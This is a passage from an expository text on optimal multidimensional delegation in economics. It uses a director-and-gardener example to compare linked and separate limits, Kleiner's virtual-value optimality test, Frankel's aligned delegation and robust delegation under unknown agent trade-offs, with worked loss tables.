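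### What the best curve looks like

The solution differs from a single-decision menu in several ways.

The gardener never gets his ideal pair. If he got it from the menu in some state, the gap there would be zero, and the director could introduce a small gap. He would lose only the square of that gap, while she would gain in proportion to it.

There is no pooling either, because total work rises strictly with s, even in the lowest states, where a rule for one decision would hold the action constant at its floor. The gardener's loss and the gap both fall as s rises. The gap is wider than the director wants in low states, though always less than 2Δ, and narrower in high states. It equals Δ only when v = k. The director accepts too much weeding relative to mowing when growth is slow, and too little when growth is fast, because this difference between states gives the gardener a reason to admit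 that growth is fast.

The incentive condition also explains why weeding sometimes falls as growth speeds up, which is the schedule's oddest property. Mowing rises throughout, and weeding is always above s. When mowing is also above s, the first term of the condition is positive, so weeding has to fall to make the second term negative. This happens near both ends of the range. A director might take such a schedule for a mistake, since everyone agrees that faster growth calls for more weeding.

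When the biases are equal, Δ is zero, so the formula gives a gap of zero. The two jobs then move together, and the best rule is a common floor at twice the bias.

### Biases of 0.2 and 0.4

Koessler and Martimort plot the case d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = 0.4, where the average bias is 0.3 and the difference is 0.2. Separate limits put floors of 0.4 on mowing and 0.8 on weeding. The line keeps the gap at 0.2 and has its floor at (0.5, 0.7). Solving their equations numerically for the best curve gives k ≈ 0.0103 and the pairs in the last column. All pairs list mowing first.

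| Growth rate s | Director's ideal | Separate floors | Line with a floor | Best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.39, 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.45, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.46, 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.95, 1.15 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.85 | 0.66, 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.20, 1.40 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.10 | 1.01, 1.02 |
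| Expected loss | 0 | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

In slow seasons the best curve stays close to the corner of the box formed by the separate floors. At s = 0.75 it is close to the line, and by the top of the range it has nearly reached the gardener's ideal. The gap shrinks from 0.39 to 0.01. Weeding dips from 0.779 at s = 0 to 0.771 at about s = 0.43 before rising, a fall too small to notice in this example.

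The separate floors already produce a gap that shrinks as growth speeds up. The gap is 0.4 when both floors bind, narrows once the gardener exceeds the floor on mowing, and is zero when growth is above 0.8. It therefore works roughly as a price, though nobody designed the box that way, which is why the best curve improves on the box by only about 5%.

The line does worse than the box. Its loss is easy to work out, because with the gap always at Δ each action misses the director's ideal by the same amount. The problem is then a single decision with bias d̄, counted twice:

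loss from the line = 2d̄² − (8/3)·d̄³.

With d̄ = 0.3 this is 0.108. The separate floors lose d² − (4/3)·d³ on each decision, or 0.029 on mowing and 0.075 on weeding. Subtracting one total from the other gives

loss from the line − loss from separate floors = (Δ²/2)·(4d̄ − 1).

When both biases are below 1/2, the line is worse than separate floors whenever the average bias, d̄, exceeds 1/4. The line gives the director her preferred gap in every state, which is worth Δ²/2, but it replaces two different floors with a single average one. A floor saves (4/3)·d³. Because this grows with the cube of the bias, a weak floor on mowing and a strong one on weeding together save more than two average floors. The difference is 2Δ²·d̄, which exceeds Δ²/2 when d̄ is above 1/4.

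With smaller biases the ranking reverses. If d₁ is 0.05 and d₂ is 0.25, the line loses 0.036 and the separate floors 0.044.

In the main example, a weighted limit does worse than either the line or the separate floors. The weights from the payoff comparison would be 0.2 on mowing and 0.4 on weeding, and the best such rule requires mowing plus twice weeding to be at least 2. It loses 0.111, while full discretion loses 0.200 and fixing both jobs in advance loses 0.167. The line, the floors and the weighted limit therefore all improve greatly on full discretion, and the choice among them matters much less.

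Koessler and Martimort recommend the line when the biases are close together, and they support this with a bound. In terms of the losses used here, the line loses less than (3/2)·Δ² more than the best curve. With Δ = 0.2 the bound is 0.06, which guarantees only that the best curve loses more than 0.048. The actual difference between the line's loss and the best curve's is about 0.01. With Δ = 0.05 the bound is below 0.004, so the line is close to optimal whatever the average bias.

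When the biases are similar, the bound justifies skipping the exact curve, but it doesn't justify linking the decisions. The line and the separate floors differ by less than Δ²/2, so when Δ is small the separate floors are nearly optimal too. A director with similar biases on both jobs can use either the line or the separate floors, whichever is easier to explain.

### What the result depends on

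The derivation assumes that the state is uniformly distributed, and Koessler and Martimort say the problem would be intractable with other distributions. They expect the absence of pooling to carry over to more general settings, but expect finding the best curve there to require numerical methods. The argument with two pairs suggests they are right about the value of discretion, since it relies on small changes around the director's preferred gap and depends little on the shape of the distribution. That argument does not support extending the exact curve to other distributions, or the threshold of 1/4, which comes directly from the uniform formulas.

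The director also has to know both biases. If she had them the wrong way round, so that mowing was the job with the bias of 0.4, the line's loss would rise from 0.108 to 0.188. The same error would also raise the loss from separate floors, from 0.104 to 0.200.

The gap deters the gardener only because he minds it, and the formulas assume that he minds a miss on either job equally. If he cared about mowing and was nearly indifferent to weeding, a wide gap made up of extra weeding would hardly stop him from claiming that growth was slow. The director would then need to know how much he cares about each job before she could draw the curve.

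With more than two decisions, there are more gaps to use, and the single function v no longer determines all the actions. The loss formula assumes one total and one gap, so the solution does not extend directly to the gardener's four adjustments to water, fertiliser, labour and plants.

The assumption of a single hidden fact matters most. Suppose the director adopts the line with a gap of 0.2 and its floor at (0.5, 0.7), but weeds and grass grow at independent rates, each uniform between 0 and 1. The gardener can then respond only to the average of the two rates. In a season with many weeds and little grass, he has to keep the gap at 0.2, although he and the director would both like it much wider. Her expected loss is 0.178, more than the 0.167 she would lose by fixing both jobs in advance and ignoring him. With separate floors she still loses 0.104, because the loss from each floor depends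 only on the growth rate for its own job.

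## The exact best set when each decision has its own hidden fact

In the uniform example with a bias of 1/4, a ceiling on the sum beats both separate caps and a fixed total, but it isn't the best possible rule. Kleiner gives a general method for recognising the best rule. It works for any number of decisions, each with its own hidden fact, and allows the principal to use lotteries.

The 2022 version of the paper had the method and its main theorem. By 2025 Kleiner had extended both to principals with more general payoffs and to agents with an outside option. The September 2026 version adds the conditions for a weighted cap, an example whose best set is not convex, and a case in which the principal must use lotteries.

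### Choosing the agent's payoff instead of the menu

With quadratic loss, the agent's payoff from action a in state s can be written as

a·s − ½|a|²,

where a·s is the sum of each action times its state and |a|² is the sum of the squared actions. This equals minus half his loss plus a term that depends only on the state, so it ranks actions in the same way. The agent's indirect utility, U(s), is the payoff he gets in state s when he makes the best choice the rule allows.

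Suppose there is one decision and the menu is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Choosing 0.5 gives the agent 0.5s − 0.125, which is a straight line in s. The other two actions give two more lines, and U is the highest of the three in each state. Its slope is the action the agent takes. The highest of several straight lines never bends downwards, so U is convex.

U also can't exceed the full-discretion payoff h(s), which is what the agent would get with no restrictions. With one decision, h(s) = ½s². The line for the action 0.5 touches h at s = 0.5, where 0.5 is the agent's ideal action, and lies below h everywhere else. A lottery with an average action of 0.5 and a variance of V gives the agent 0.5s − 0.125 − V/2, a parallel line that never reaches h.

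So every rule produces a convex function that is never above h. Kleiner proves the converse, that every such function U comes from some rule. The constructed rule sets the average action in each state equal to the slope of U and adds just enough risk to bring the agent's payoff down to U. Because U is never above h, the required risk is never negative.

The condition has to hold even for states that never occur. For example, the payoff −0.1 − 0.5s is below h for every s between 0 and 1. Its slope requires an average action of −0.5, but taking −0.5 for certain yields only −0.125 − 0.5s, and risk would reduce that further, so no rule can deliver the payoff. The condition fails at s = −0.5, where the line is above h.

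This makes the principal's problem much simpler, because convexity guarantees that the agent prefers the truth to every possible lie and she no longer has to check. The average of two achievable functions is also achievable, which isn't true when the menu has no lotteries.

### Whose payoff to raise

The principal's payoff, in the same units, is the agent's minus the bias times the action:

U(s) − Σ bᵢaᵢ.

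Each action (or average action, if there is a lottery) is a slope of U. The principal's payoff therefore depends on the rule only through U, so two rules that give the agent the same payoff in every state are equally good for the principal.

With one uniformly distributed state, her expected payoff is the average of U minus b times the average slope of U. The average slope between 0 and 1 is U(1) − U(0), so her expected payoff is

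∫ U(s) ds − b·U(1) + b·U(0).

This is a weighted sum of the agent's payoffs in different states. Every state has a weight of 1 per unit of length, the lowest state has an extra weight of b, and the highest has an extra weight of −b. Kleiner calls these weights virtual values. The principal wants to raise the agent's payoff in states with positive weight and lower it in states with negative weight. She wants the agent worse off in the highest state and better off in the lowest, because the difference between those payoffs is the average action, which he makes too high.

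If the density of states is f, the weight inside the range becomes f + b·f′. This weight is negative where f falls at a proportional rate greater than 1/b, which is exactly when a narrow gap in a single-decision menu helps the principal.

For two uniform decisions with the same bias, the states fill a square with sides of length 1. The first state is on the horizontal axis and the second is on the vertical axis. The virtual value is 1 per unit area inside the square, b per unit length along the left and bottom edges, and −b per unit length along the right and top edges.

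### Testing a candidate

A pooling region is a set of states in which the agent gets the same action or the same lottery, so U is linear across the region. In most regions with a plain action, that action is the agent's ideal in just one state, which may lie outside the range that can occur. U equals h at that state.

Kleiner's main theorem is that a rule is optimal if it meets two conditions in each pooling region separately. First, the virtual values in the region add up to at least zero. Second, the principal cannot gain by replacing the linear piece of U with any other convex function that does not exceed the ceiling h.

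In symbols, let μ_Q be the virtual values in region Q. Let δ_Q be a single weight of the same total size, placed at the state where U equals h, or zero if no such state exists. The conditions are

μ_Q(Q) ≥ 0 and μ_Q ≤cx δ_Q.

The second inequality is in the convex order, meaning that for every convex function φ, the sum of φ weighted by μ_Q is no larger than the sum weighted by δ_Q.

The proof that this is enough is short. Let V be the indirect utility of some other rule, and let s* be the state in Q where U equals h. Then

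∫ V dμ_Q ≤ μ_Q(Q)·V(s*) ≤ μ_Q(Q)·U(s*) = ∫ U dμ_Q.

The first step uses the convex order. The second holds because V can't exceed h at s*. The last holds because U is linear on Q, and the convex order gives equality for linear functions. So V does no better than U in any region. The test is also necessary, as long as U has a well-defined slope at almost every point where the virtual values put weight.

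The familiar cap on one decision passes. Its pooling region runs from the cap c up to 1, with a weight of 1 per unit of length and −b at the end. These weights have to balance around c, just as weights on a plank balance around a pivot:

½(1 − c)² = b·(1 − c), so c = 1 − 2b.

With more decisions, suppose the principal offers a convex set with a smooth boundary. Under quadratic loss, the agent picks the allowed action nearest to his ideal, so all the states on a ray leaving the boundary at a right angle lead to the same action. Kleiner shows that the set is optimal exactly when two conditions hold:

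- No virtual value inside the set is negative.
- On every such ray, ∫ (x − z)·ν(x) dx, taken over distances x greater than z, is at most zero for every z > 0 and equals zero at z = 0.

Here ν(x) is the virtual value at distance x from the boundary, adjusted for how neighbouring rays spread apart. The integral measures the principal's gain from tilting U upwards beyond distance z. Equality at z = 0 is the earlier balancing condition.

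The 2022 version applies this to an agent who overreacts. Each state is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. The agent wants each action to equal its state, while the principal wants it to equal only a fraction of the state. If that fraction is one half, the best separate limits are 1/6 on either side of zero. The best joint set is a convex, rounded square. It lets the agent go to about 0.20 on one decision if he leaves the other at zero, but only to about 0.15 on each if he moves both by the same amount.

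### Large biases and a straight line

The example with a constant bias works out differently because two edges of the square have positive weights. Consider a line of states that rises from left to right at 45 degrees. The difference between the two states, d, is the same all along it, while their sum runs from |d| to 2 − |d|. Relative to the width of a thin strip around the line, the weight inside the square is 1 − |d|, centred on a sum of 1. The lower end adds b and the upper end subtracts b. The sum at which these weights balance is

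[(1 − |d|) + b·|d| − b·(2 − |d|)] / (1 − |d|) = 1 − 2b.

The weights balance where the actions sum to 1 − 2b, whatever the difference is. If b is at least 1/2, this sum is no higher than the sum of any possible pair of states, so every line passes the test. The best set is therefore the straight line on which the two actions add up to 1 − 2b, the same fixed total as in the argument with an observable difference.

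When b is below 1/2, some states add up to less than 1 − 2b. In those states the principal does better to let the agent take his ideal, as a ceiling does. The pooling regions then lose the lower ends of many of the 45-degree lines, along with their positive weights. The remaining weights don't balance at the same sum for every d, so a straight boundary can't pass the test.

### Small biases and a curved boundary

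With a smaller bias, the agent chooses each action on the boundary in every state along a line segment, which starts at right angles to the boundary and ends at an edge of the square. Where the boundary bulges outwards, neighbouring segments fan out, so distant states count for more. If the boundary has curvature k, the weight of a state at distance x from it is multiplied by 1 + kx. k is negative where the boundary bends inwards, so distant states count for less there.

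Take a segment of length ℓ that ends at the top edge, at an angle θ to the vertical. The weights balance at the boundary if

∫ x·(1 + kx) dx = b·ℓ·(1 + kℓ)/cos θ, with the integral running from 0 to ℓ.

The left side is the pull of the states inside the square, and the right side is the pull of the edge. Curvature depends on the second derivative of the boundary, so the equation is a second-order differential equation for the boundary's shape. When the boundary is level, k and θ are both zero and the equation gives ℓ = 2b, the same cap as for a single decision.

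In the uniform case the equation can be integrated once. Let w be 1 − a₂, the distance from the action on the second decision to the top edge. Let m be the rate of exchange, meaning how much the agent can add to the second decision for each unit he gives up on the first. Then

w²·(3b − w)·(1 + m²) = constant.

The expression w²(3b − w) is largest at w = 2b, so the rate of exchange is lowest where the second action equals 1 − 2b, the level of the separate cap. The rate rises on either side of that point.

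At the point where the two actions are equal, the rate is one for one by symmetry. It is also one for one at the far end of the boundary, where the agent's ideal is (0, 1). In that corner of the square, almost all the weight lies on the two edges. The weight is positive on the left edge and negative on the top edge, and the two cancel only if the segments run at 45 degrees.

The rate falls below one and then climbs back. Along the edge of a convex set, it could move in only one direction, so this set is not convex. Kleiner shows that the solution is unique and that no closed convex set is optimal for any bias below 1/2.

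Solving the conditions numerically for b = 1/4 gives this boundary. The other half is its mirror image, with the two decisions exchanged.

| First action | Highest second action, curved boundary | Highest second action, best ceiling on the sum | Rate of exchange on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
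| −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The curve lets the actions sum to 0.71 when they are equal, but only to 0.59 at the far end. It is a compromise with the sliding limit that the principal would use if she could see the difference between the states. Around the middle of the table, the agent must give up about 0.16 on the first decision to gain 0.1 on the second. This discourages him from exaggerating the difference between the states to raise the larger action.

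The set isn't convex because its boundary bends inwards where the second action is above 0.5. The pairs (−0.20, 0.80) and (0.16, 0.50) are both allowed. Halfway between them is about (−0.02, 0.65), but when the first action is −0.02, the second can't exceed 0.63. If the principal also allowed the missing pairs in between, the agent would choose them in states where she doesn't want him to.

The bottom row also has a negative action, although no state is negative. When the states are 0 and 1, the agent's ideal is (0, 1) and the principal's is (−0.25, 0.75). She is willing to let him go above 0.61 on the second decision if he accepts a lower action than he wants on the first. He wants zero on the first, so the lower action has to be negative, and he ends up at (−0.20, 0.80), close to her ideal. This works if zero is just a standard level. If it were a physical minimum, as it is for water, this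 part of the boundary wouldn't be available and the solution would change.

When the bias is small, the boundary is almost level at 1 − 2b for most of its length, because it covers a long horizontal distance and can rise only a little. The best set is then close to the box formed by separate caps, with the corner rounded off. This is why separate caps beat a ceiling on the sum when the bias is below about 0.15.

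The inward bend depends on the principal knowing exactly how the agent trades one decision against the other. When she doesn't, convex sets are optimal for broad classes of possible preferences, as Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) show in *Robust Delegation*.

### When lotteries are unnecessary

The test compares a candidate with every possible rule, so if an ordinary menu passes, the principal cannot do better by using lotteries. The straight line and the curved set both pass.

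In an optimal rule that meets the theorem's smoothness condition, a lottery can appear only in a region whose virtual values add up to exactly zero. Changing the risk in a lottery changes the agent's payoff by the same amount in every state where he gets that lottery. If the virtual values across those states add up to more than zero, the principal prefers to raise his payoff by removing the risk. On the segments of the uniform example, they always add up to more than zero.

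With one decision, allowing lotteries doesn't affect whether an interval is optimal. In Kleiner's setting, the conditions for an interval to be optimal are the same as those Amador and Bagwell found for rules without lotteries. If adding a lottery above the interval would help the principal, so would adding a plain action, because her payoff is a weighted sum of the agent's payoffs and changes in proportion to the tilt in U.

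This argument fails with several decisions. A lottery can raise the agent's payoff along one ray and hardly anywhere else. But a new plain action must be the ideal action in some state, so U must rise to h in that state, and convexity then raises U in the surrounding states too. A convex set could therefore fail the test even though no other ordinary menu does better. Kleiner shows that in some problems every optimal rule uses lotteries, for example when the principal cares little about decisions on which the two parties agree.

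### Finding a candidate

The test can confirm or reject a proposed rule, but it seldom produces one. In the uniform example, symmetry and the straight edges of the square made the balancing condition much easier to solve. With an uneven distribution or a third decision, such shortcuts are generally unavailable, and the principal may not know in advance which states to pool or whether the pooling regions are segments or something larger.

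The same difficulty arises in a closely related economics problem, in which a monopolist sells products with two attributes to customers who privately know how much they value each attribute. The customers' payoff is again a convex function that the seller chooses. It must stay above zero because customers can refuse to buy, whereas in delegation it must stay below h. In 1998 Jean-Charles Rochet and Philippe Choné published a test for the seller's best price list and applied it to customers whose valuations are spread evenly over a square.

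Rochet and Choné's test was sound, but they solved the example incorrectly. McCann and Zhang (2023), in *Comment on "Ironing, sweeping and multidimensional screening"*, found that the solution contradicts itself. It assumed that a straight line separates the customers who share a product from those who each get their own. Near one end of that line, the second attribute would have to increase by at least 0.9 over a distance in which the other conditions allow less than 0.6. The true border is curved, and the published solution left out a group of customers who share products in a more complicated pattern.

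In a companion paper, *A duality and free boundary approach to adverse selection* (2023), McCann and Zhang derived new equations for the missing group and proved that any convex solution to them is the unique optimum. McCann, Rankin and Zhang described the solution for a family of squares in *The monopolist's free boundary problem in the plane* (2024), assuming it is smooth up to the edges. They note that the problem is widely considered "analytically intractable" when customers and products both vary in more than one way.

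It took about 25 years to correct the solution for a uniform square, even though economists had a valid test all along. A principal with four decisions and an irregular distribution would probably have to search for a good set numerically and use the test to judge how close it is to the best one.

### What the exact set is worth

Kleiner doesn't report how much the curved set gains over a simple cap. His method does provide a way to bound the gain, however. Suppose the principal replaces the virtual values with a set of weights γ, none of them negative, for which every convex function has at least as large a weighted sum. Then for any achievable U,

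∫ U dμ ≤ ∫ U dγ ≤ ∫ h dγ.

The first inequality holds because U is convex, and the second because U never exceeds h. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the rule, so it limits what any rule can achieve. With the best choice of γ, the limit is exact.

Even a rough choice of γ can be informative. In the uniform example, suppose the principal gathers up the virtual values along the 45-degree lines only. For a bias of at most 1/2, the bound then says that no rule can have an expected loss below

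2b² − (16/3)·b³ + 4b⁴.

This is also what she would lose if she could see the difference between the states.

| Bias on each decision | Loss from the better simple rule | Lower bound on the loss from any rule | Most that any rule could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0173 (separate caps) | 0.0151 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.0643 (ceiling on the sum) | 0.0573 | 11% |
| 0.40 | 0.0820 (ceiling on the sum) | 0.0811 | 1% |
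| 0.50 | 0.0833 (ceiling on the sum) | 0.0833 | 0% |

The actual saving can be much smaller than the bound. At a bias of 1/4, integrating over the numerical solution gives a loss of about 0.0624 for the curved set, only 3% less than the ceiling's 0.0643.

The curve reduces the principal's overall loss only slightly because it does better in some states and worse in others. When both states are 1, she loses 0.31 under the curve and 0.36 under the ceiling. When they are 0 and 1, she loses 0.004 instead of 0.012. But when they are 0.5 and 1, she loses 0.073 instead of 0.060, because under the curve the agent must give up more to raise the second action, so he keeps it too low.

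The more decisions there are, the less a better rule can gain on each one. This follows from Frankel's result that caps come close to the principal's ideal when there are many independent decisions. In the uniform case with equal biases, a fixed total loses 1/12 across all N decisions, so even a perfect rule could reduce the loss by at most 1/(12N) per decision, which is 0.021 with four decisions and 0.004 with twenty.

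These figures assume uniform states and equal biases. With other distributions, a weighted cap could fall further short of the best set, and the principal would have to recalculate the bound. She can do that without finding the best set, because any valid choice of γ gives an upper bound on how much she loses by using the cap.

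## Limits for an agent whose trade-offs are unknown

The best set in the uniform example bends inwards, and the bend helps the director only if she can predict how much water the gardener will give up for more fertiliser. But she may know that he wants too much and not by how much, or she may know what he would like best but not what he would settle for.

If the principal can assign probabilities to the agent's possible tastes, she can choose the rule with the best average result. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, does this for one decision and finds that a single cap is best if the principal's payoff is concave enough. With several decisions there are far more possible tastes, and Frankel considers the calculation infeasible. The usual alternative, max-min, is to choose the rule with the best worst-case result over a stated set of possible agents. The worst case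 applies only to the agent's tastes, since the principal still knows how likely the states are and averages over them.

Two theories use this criterion, but the fixed total is the best rule in one and worse than giving the agent no choice in the other.

### Rules that make every agent behave alike

*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) takes its title from rules under which the same way of playing is best for every agent the principal thinks possible and would also be best for an agent who shared her aims. Such a rule makes the agent's tastes irrelevant. With a single decision, the only such rule gives the agent no say, but with several decisions, some of these rules are useful.

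The list of water quantities for ten flower beds is an example, and it doesn't depend on quadratic loss or a constant bias. It only requires that the gardener, like the director, values extra water more where the soil is drier. If he gave a dry bed less water than a wet one, both he and the director would prefer to swap the two quantities. So every possible gardener ranks the beds honestly. Frankel compares this to a strict grading curve, on which the top 10% of students get an A and the next 15% an A-minus.

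The list is also the best the director can do if the gardener's tastes might be extreme. One possible gardener cares overwhelmingly about the average amount of water, then about how widely the amounts vary, and so on, and considers the beds only to break ties. Under a more flexible rule, he would pick the same collection of quantities whatever the soil is like. The director would then effectively be using a list that he chose, when she could have chosen a better one herself.

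If the gardener must decide on each bed before seeing the next, he can't rank them all, so Frankel replaces the ranking with a sequential quota, in which the gardener uses up the list one quantity at a time. This requires more agreement between the parties. Two people can agree that drier beds need more water and still disagree about whether to use the large quantity on a moderately dry bed now or save it for an unknown bed later. Under quadratic loss they agree on this choice, because both compare the current bed with the average of the beds to come.

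Frankel's figures for uniform states show how much the principal loses as a result. Each figure is the share of the possible gain from delegation that a rule achieves, where 0% means deciding without the agent and 100% means the principal's ideal actions are taken in every state.

| Rule | Two decisions, all states seen first | Two decisions, one at a time | Three decisions, all states seen first | Three decisions, one at a time |
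|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best list | 33% | 19% | 50% | 31% |
| Best fixed total | 50% | 25% | 67% | 39% |

Lists are also awkward when some decisions matter more than others. Suppose the first of two beds counts twice as much as the second to both parties. The best list then has three quantities and uses a lottery. If the first bed ranks as drier, it gets the medium or high quantity with equal odds, and the second gets the low one. If the first bed ranks as wetter, it gets the low or medium quantity, and the second gets the high one. With a fixed total, the only change needed is to count the first bed's quantity twice.

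### A bias of unknown size

The fixed total does better than the list because it relies on a stronger assumption about the agent. Frankel derives it for an agent with quadratic loss and the same bias on every decision. The principal doesn't need to know the size of the bias, because it changes the total the agent wants but not how he divides a fixed total. Suppose the director's ideal amounts for three beds are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and she has fixed the total at 1.5. A gardener will choose 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 whether he wants 0.1 too much on each bed, 5 too much on each, or the same amount too little on each.

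She does need to know how her own ideal amounts vary, because that determines the total. In the earlier examples she had to work this out from the distribution of the gardener's ideals, so she needed to know his bias. She doesn't need to know it if she has direct experience of what the beds need on average.

If the gardener's bias could be arbitrarily large, no rule offers a better guarantee than fixing the total. A gardener with an enormous bias picks the largest total allowed, regardless of the soil. Any rule therefore fixes the total in practice, so the person delegating does best to set it at the right level and leave everything else to him.

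If she is sure that the gardener wants too much, a ceiling is again better than a fixed total at the same level. Her worst-case loss is the same under both rules, because a heavily biased gardener always reaches the ceiling. With two decisions and uniform ideals, that loss is 0.083. If the gardener has no bias, she still loses 0.083 under the fixed total but only 0.042 under the ceiling.

A fixed total protects the principal against a bias of unknown size only if she knows the bias's direction. If she doesn't know whether the agent overdoes water or fertiliser, she can't choose the weights in the total.

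It also fails against a teacher who would rather give everyone a B. Frankel's remedy is to fix the sum of the squared actions as well as the sum. Suppose the agent's ideal on each decision is c·pᵢ + b, where pᵢ is the principal's ideal and c is a positive number she doesn't know. A small c means that he prefers moderate actions, and a large c that he prefers extreme ones. His payoff is then

2c·Σ aᵢpᵢ + 2b·Σ aᵢ − Σ aᵢ² + terms that depend only on the states.

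With both sums fixed, he does best by making Σ aᵢpᵢ as large as possible, which is what she wants whatever b and c are. He sets the gaps between the actions in proportion to the gaps between her ideals and scales them to the prescribed spread. In the three-bed example, with her ideals uniform, the best prescription is a total of 1.5 and a sum of squares of about 0.89. He chooses about 0.80, 0.35 and 0.35, which is more spread out than she would like because her ideals happen to be closer together than usual.

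The extra protection increases the principal's loss. For three uniform decisions, her total loss is 0.083 when she fixes the sum of the actions, 0.111 when she also fixes the sum of their squares, and 0.125 with a list. As the number of decisions grows, the first figure stays at 0.083, while the second approaches 0.100 and the third 0.167. With only two decisions, fixing both sums determines the two actions up to their order, so the rule is a list.

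In each case the principal fixes whatever the agent might care about for reasons she doesn't share, and lets him decide the rest. Bergemann, Gan and Li, in *Managing persuasion robustly*, find that quotas play a similar role when a decision-maker commits to a rule before an adviser chooses what information to provide. She doesn't know his aims or what he could find out.

### Knowing the agent's ideal but not his second choice

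Alonso and colleagues assume the opposite kind of ignorance. Their principal knows the agent's ideal combination in every state, and so knows his bias exactly, but she doesn't know how he ranks the other combinations. She assumes only that moving in a straight line towards his ideal always makes him better off. His tastes may even change from one state to the next.

If the director gives the gardener full discretion, she knows he will choose his ideal combination. Under any restriction, his choice depends on which compromises he prefers, which she can't predict. If she forbids his favourite combination, he might use less water, less fertiliser, or less of both.

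She can still tell that he won't choose some of the allowed combinations. If the straight line from one allowed combination to the gardener's ideal passes through another, he prefers the second whatever his trade-offs, because it is closer to his ideal along the same line. Alonso and colleagues call the remaining combinations the visible set, because he could see them if he stood at his ideal and looked towards the allowed set.

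For any visible combination, some tastes would lead the agent to choose it, because he may hardly mind moving along the line from his ideal to that combination but strongly dislike moving off the line. The principal's worst case in a given state is therefore the visible combination she likes least.

### Why filling in the set never hurts

The principal can therefore fill in any set until it is convex without weakening her guarantee, provided that a mixture of two combinations is never worse for her than the worse of the two. Quadratic loss satisfies this condition.

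Suppose she fills in the holes and dents in the allowed set. If the gardener's ideal lies in a part she has just added, he chooses it. Before, he could have chosen any combination visible from his ideal. His ideal is a mixture of some of those combinations, so it is at least as good for her as the worst of them. If his ideal still lies outside the enlarged set, every combination now visible from it is a mixture of ones that were visible before, so each is also at least as good for her as the worst of those.

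Suppose the director delegates a single decision, allowing the gardener to use up to 0.3 of water, or 0.7 and above, and his ideal is 0.45. Under quadratic loss he chooses 0.3, as the director hopes. But if he fears a shortage much more than a surplus, he will choose 0.7, a risk the director can remove by allowing 0.45.

For one decision, the best rule under this kind of uncertainty is therefore always an interval, with the same ends as the best interval for an agent with known tastes. This is because an agent whose ideal lies outside an interval chooses the nearer end, whatever its tastes. With several decisions, the uncertainty changes the best rule and removes the reason for Kleiner's inward-bending boundary.

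Adding the actions that lie between those already allowed never hurts the principal, but it doesn't always help her. Alonso and colleagues show that every optimal set is convex if the agent's possible ideals form a convex set, all of them can occur, and the principal strictly prefers mixtures. An earlier version of their slides mentions an exception when his ideals don't form a convex set and his aims match hers exactly. She can then offer him only those ideals, with nothing in between, and be no worse off. The convexity result also holds if she knows only a range in which his ideal lies.

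### Lines and flat edges

The same reasoning rules out the fixed total. With two decisions, it restricts the gardener to a straight line in the plane. If his ideal is off that line, no other allowed point lies between it and any point on the line, so she has to reckon with his choosing any of them. She would do at least as well by picking one of those points herself. Alonso and colleagues prove that any set with fewer dimensions than the agent's range of ideals is worse than no delegation.

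The worst case can arise with ordinary preferences. In the example with two uniform decisions and a bias of 2/3 on each, fixing the total at −1/3 was the best rule for an agent who cared equally about both. Suppose instead that he cares almost only about the second decision. In every state he sets it at his own ideal and lowers the first enough to meet the required total. When the states are 0.9 and 0.3, he chooses about (−0.63, 0.30), although her ideal is (0.23, −0.37). Her expected loss is 1.06, more than six times what she would lose without him.

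A ceiling on the total leaves the agent free below it, so the allowed set isn't thin. But its edge is flat, and an agent whose ideal lies above the ceiling can choose any point on that edge. For two decisions, Alonso and colleagues show that any optimal set is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no straight stretches. They conclude that "one linear quota is not optimal". The theorem requires the agent's ideals to fill a strictly convex region, such as a disk, and the principal's payoff to be strictly concave. It doesn't cover ideals distributed uniformly over a square, because a square has straight sides.

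A curved edge is safer than a straight one. Suppose the agent's ideal is 0.01 outside the allowed set. If the nearest edge is straight and one unit long, a straight line from his ideal can reach any point on it without first crossing the set, so even this tiny restriction may change his action a lot. If the set is a disk of radius 0.5, such lines reach only the part of the boundary within about 0.1 of the nearest point, which limits the change.

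### The disk example

The clearest example also uses a disk. The state is a point in a disk of radius 1, and all directions from the centre are equally likely. The agent's ideal is the state. The principal's ideal lies in the same direction but only a fraction λ as far from the centre, so λ measures how well their aims match. The gardener and the director, for instance, might agree on the right mix of changes to the standard plan but not on how big the changes should be.

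If the principal knows that the agent will pick the allowed point nearest his ideal, the best set is a smaller disk. When the state's distance from the centre is uniform between 0 and 1, the disk's radius is λ/(2 − λ). She enlarges the disk as his aims come closer to hers.

When the principal doesn't know the agent's trade-offs, she should allow only the centre if λ is below 1/2 and everything if λ is above 1/2. The allowed set therefore jumps in size at 1/2 instead of growing gradually. At exactly 1/2, every disk around the centre gives her the same guarantee.

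Quadratic loss makes this easy to check. Let the state be at distance t from the centre and the allowed disk have radius r. When t is at most r, the agent takes his ideal and she loses (1 − λ)²t². When t is greater than r, the visible part of the disk is an arc that ends where lines from his ideal just touch the circle. Those end points are the worst for her, and her loss there is λ²t² + (1 − 2λ)r². A single formula covers both cases:

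worst-case loss = λ²t² + (1 − 2λ)·(the smaller of r and t)².

The first term is her loss if she allows only the centre. The second is the effect of giving him discretion, and its sign depends only on whether λ is above or below 1/2. If giving him some discretion reduces her loss, giving him more reduces it further.

Alonso and colleagues describe a principal and an agent who agree on which direction to move but not on how far. Limiting only the distance changes the direction in unpredictable ways. At λ = 0.6, the principal never wants to go further than 0.6 from the centre, yet the best guarantee comes from letting the agent go as far as 1.

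That guarantee is expensive if his tastes turn out to be ordinary. With the distance from the centre uniform, the losses are as follows.

| Alignment λ | Rule | Loss if he picks the nearest allowed point | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Centre only | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.4 | Disk of radius 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| 0.4 | Full discretion | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.6 | Centre only | 0.120 | 0.120 |
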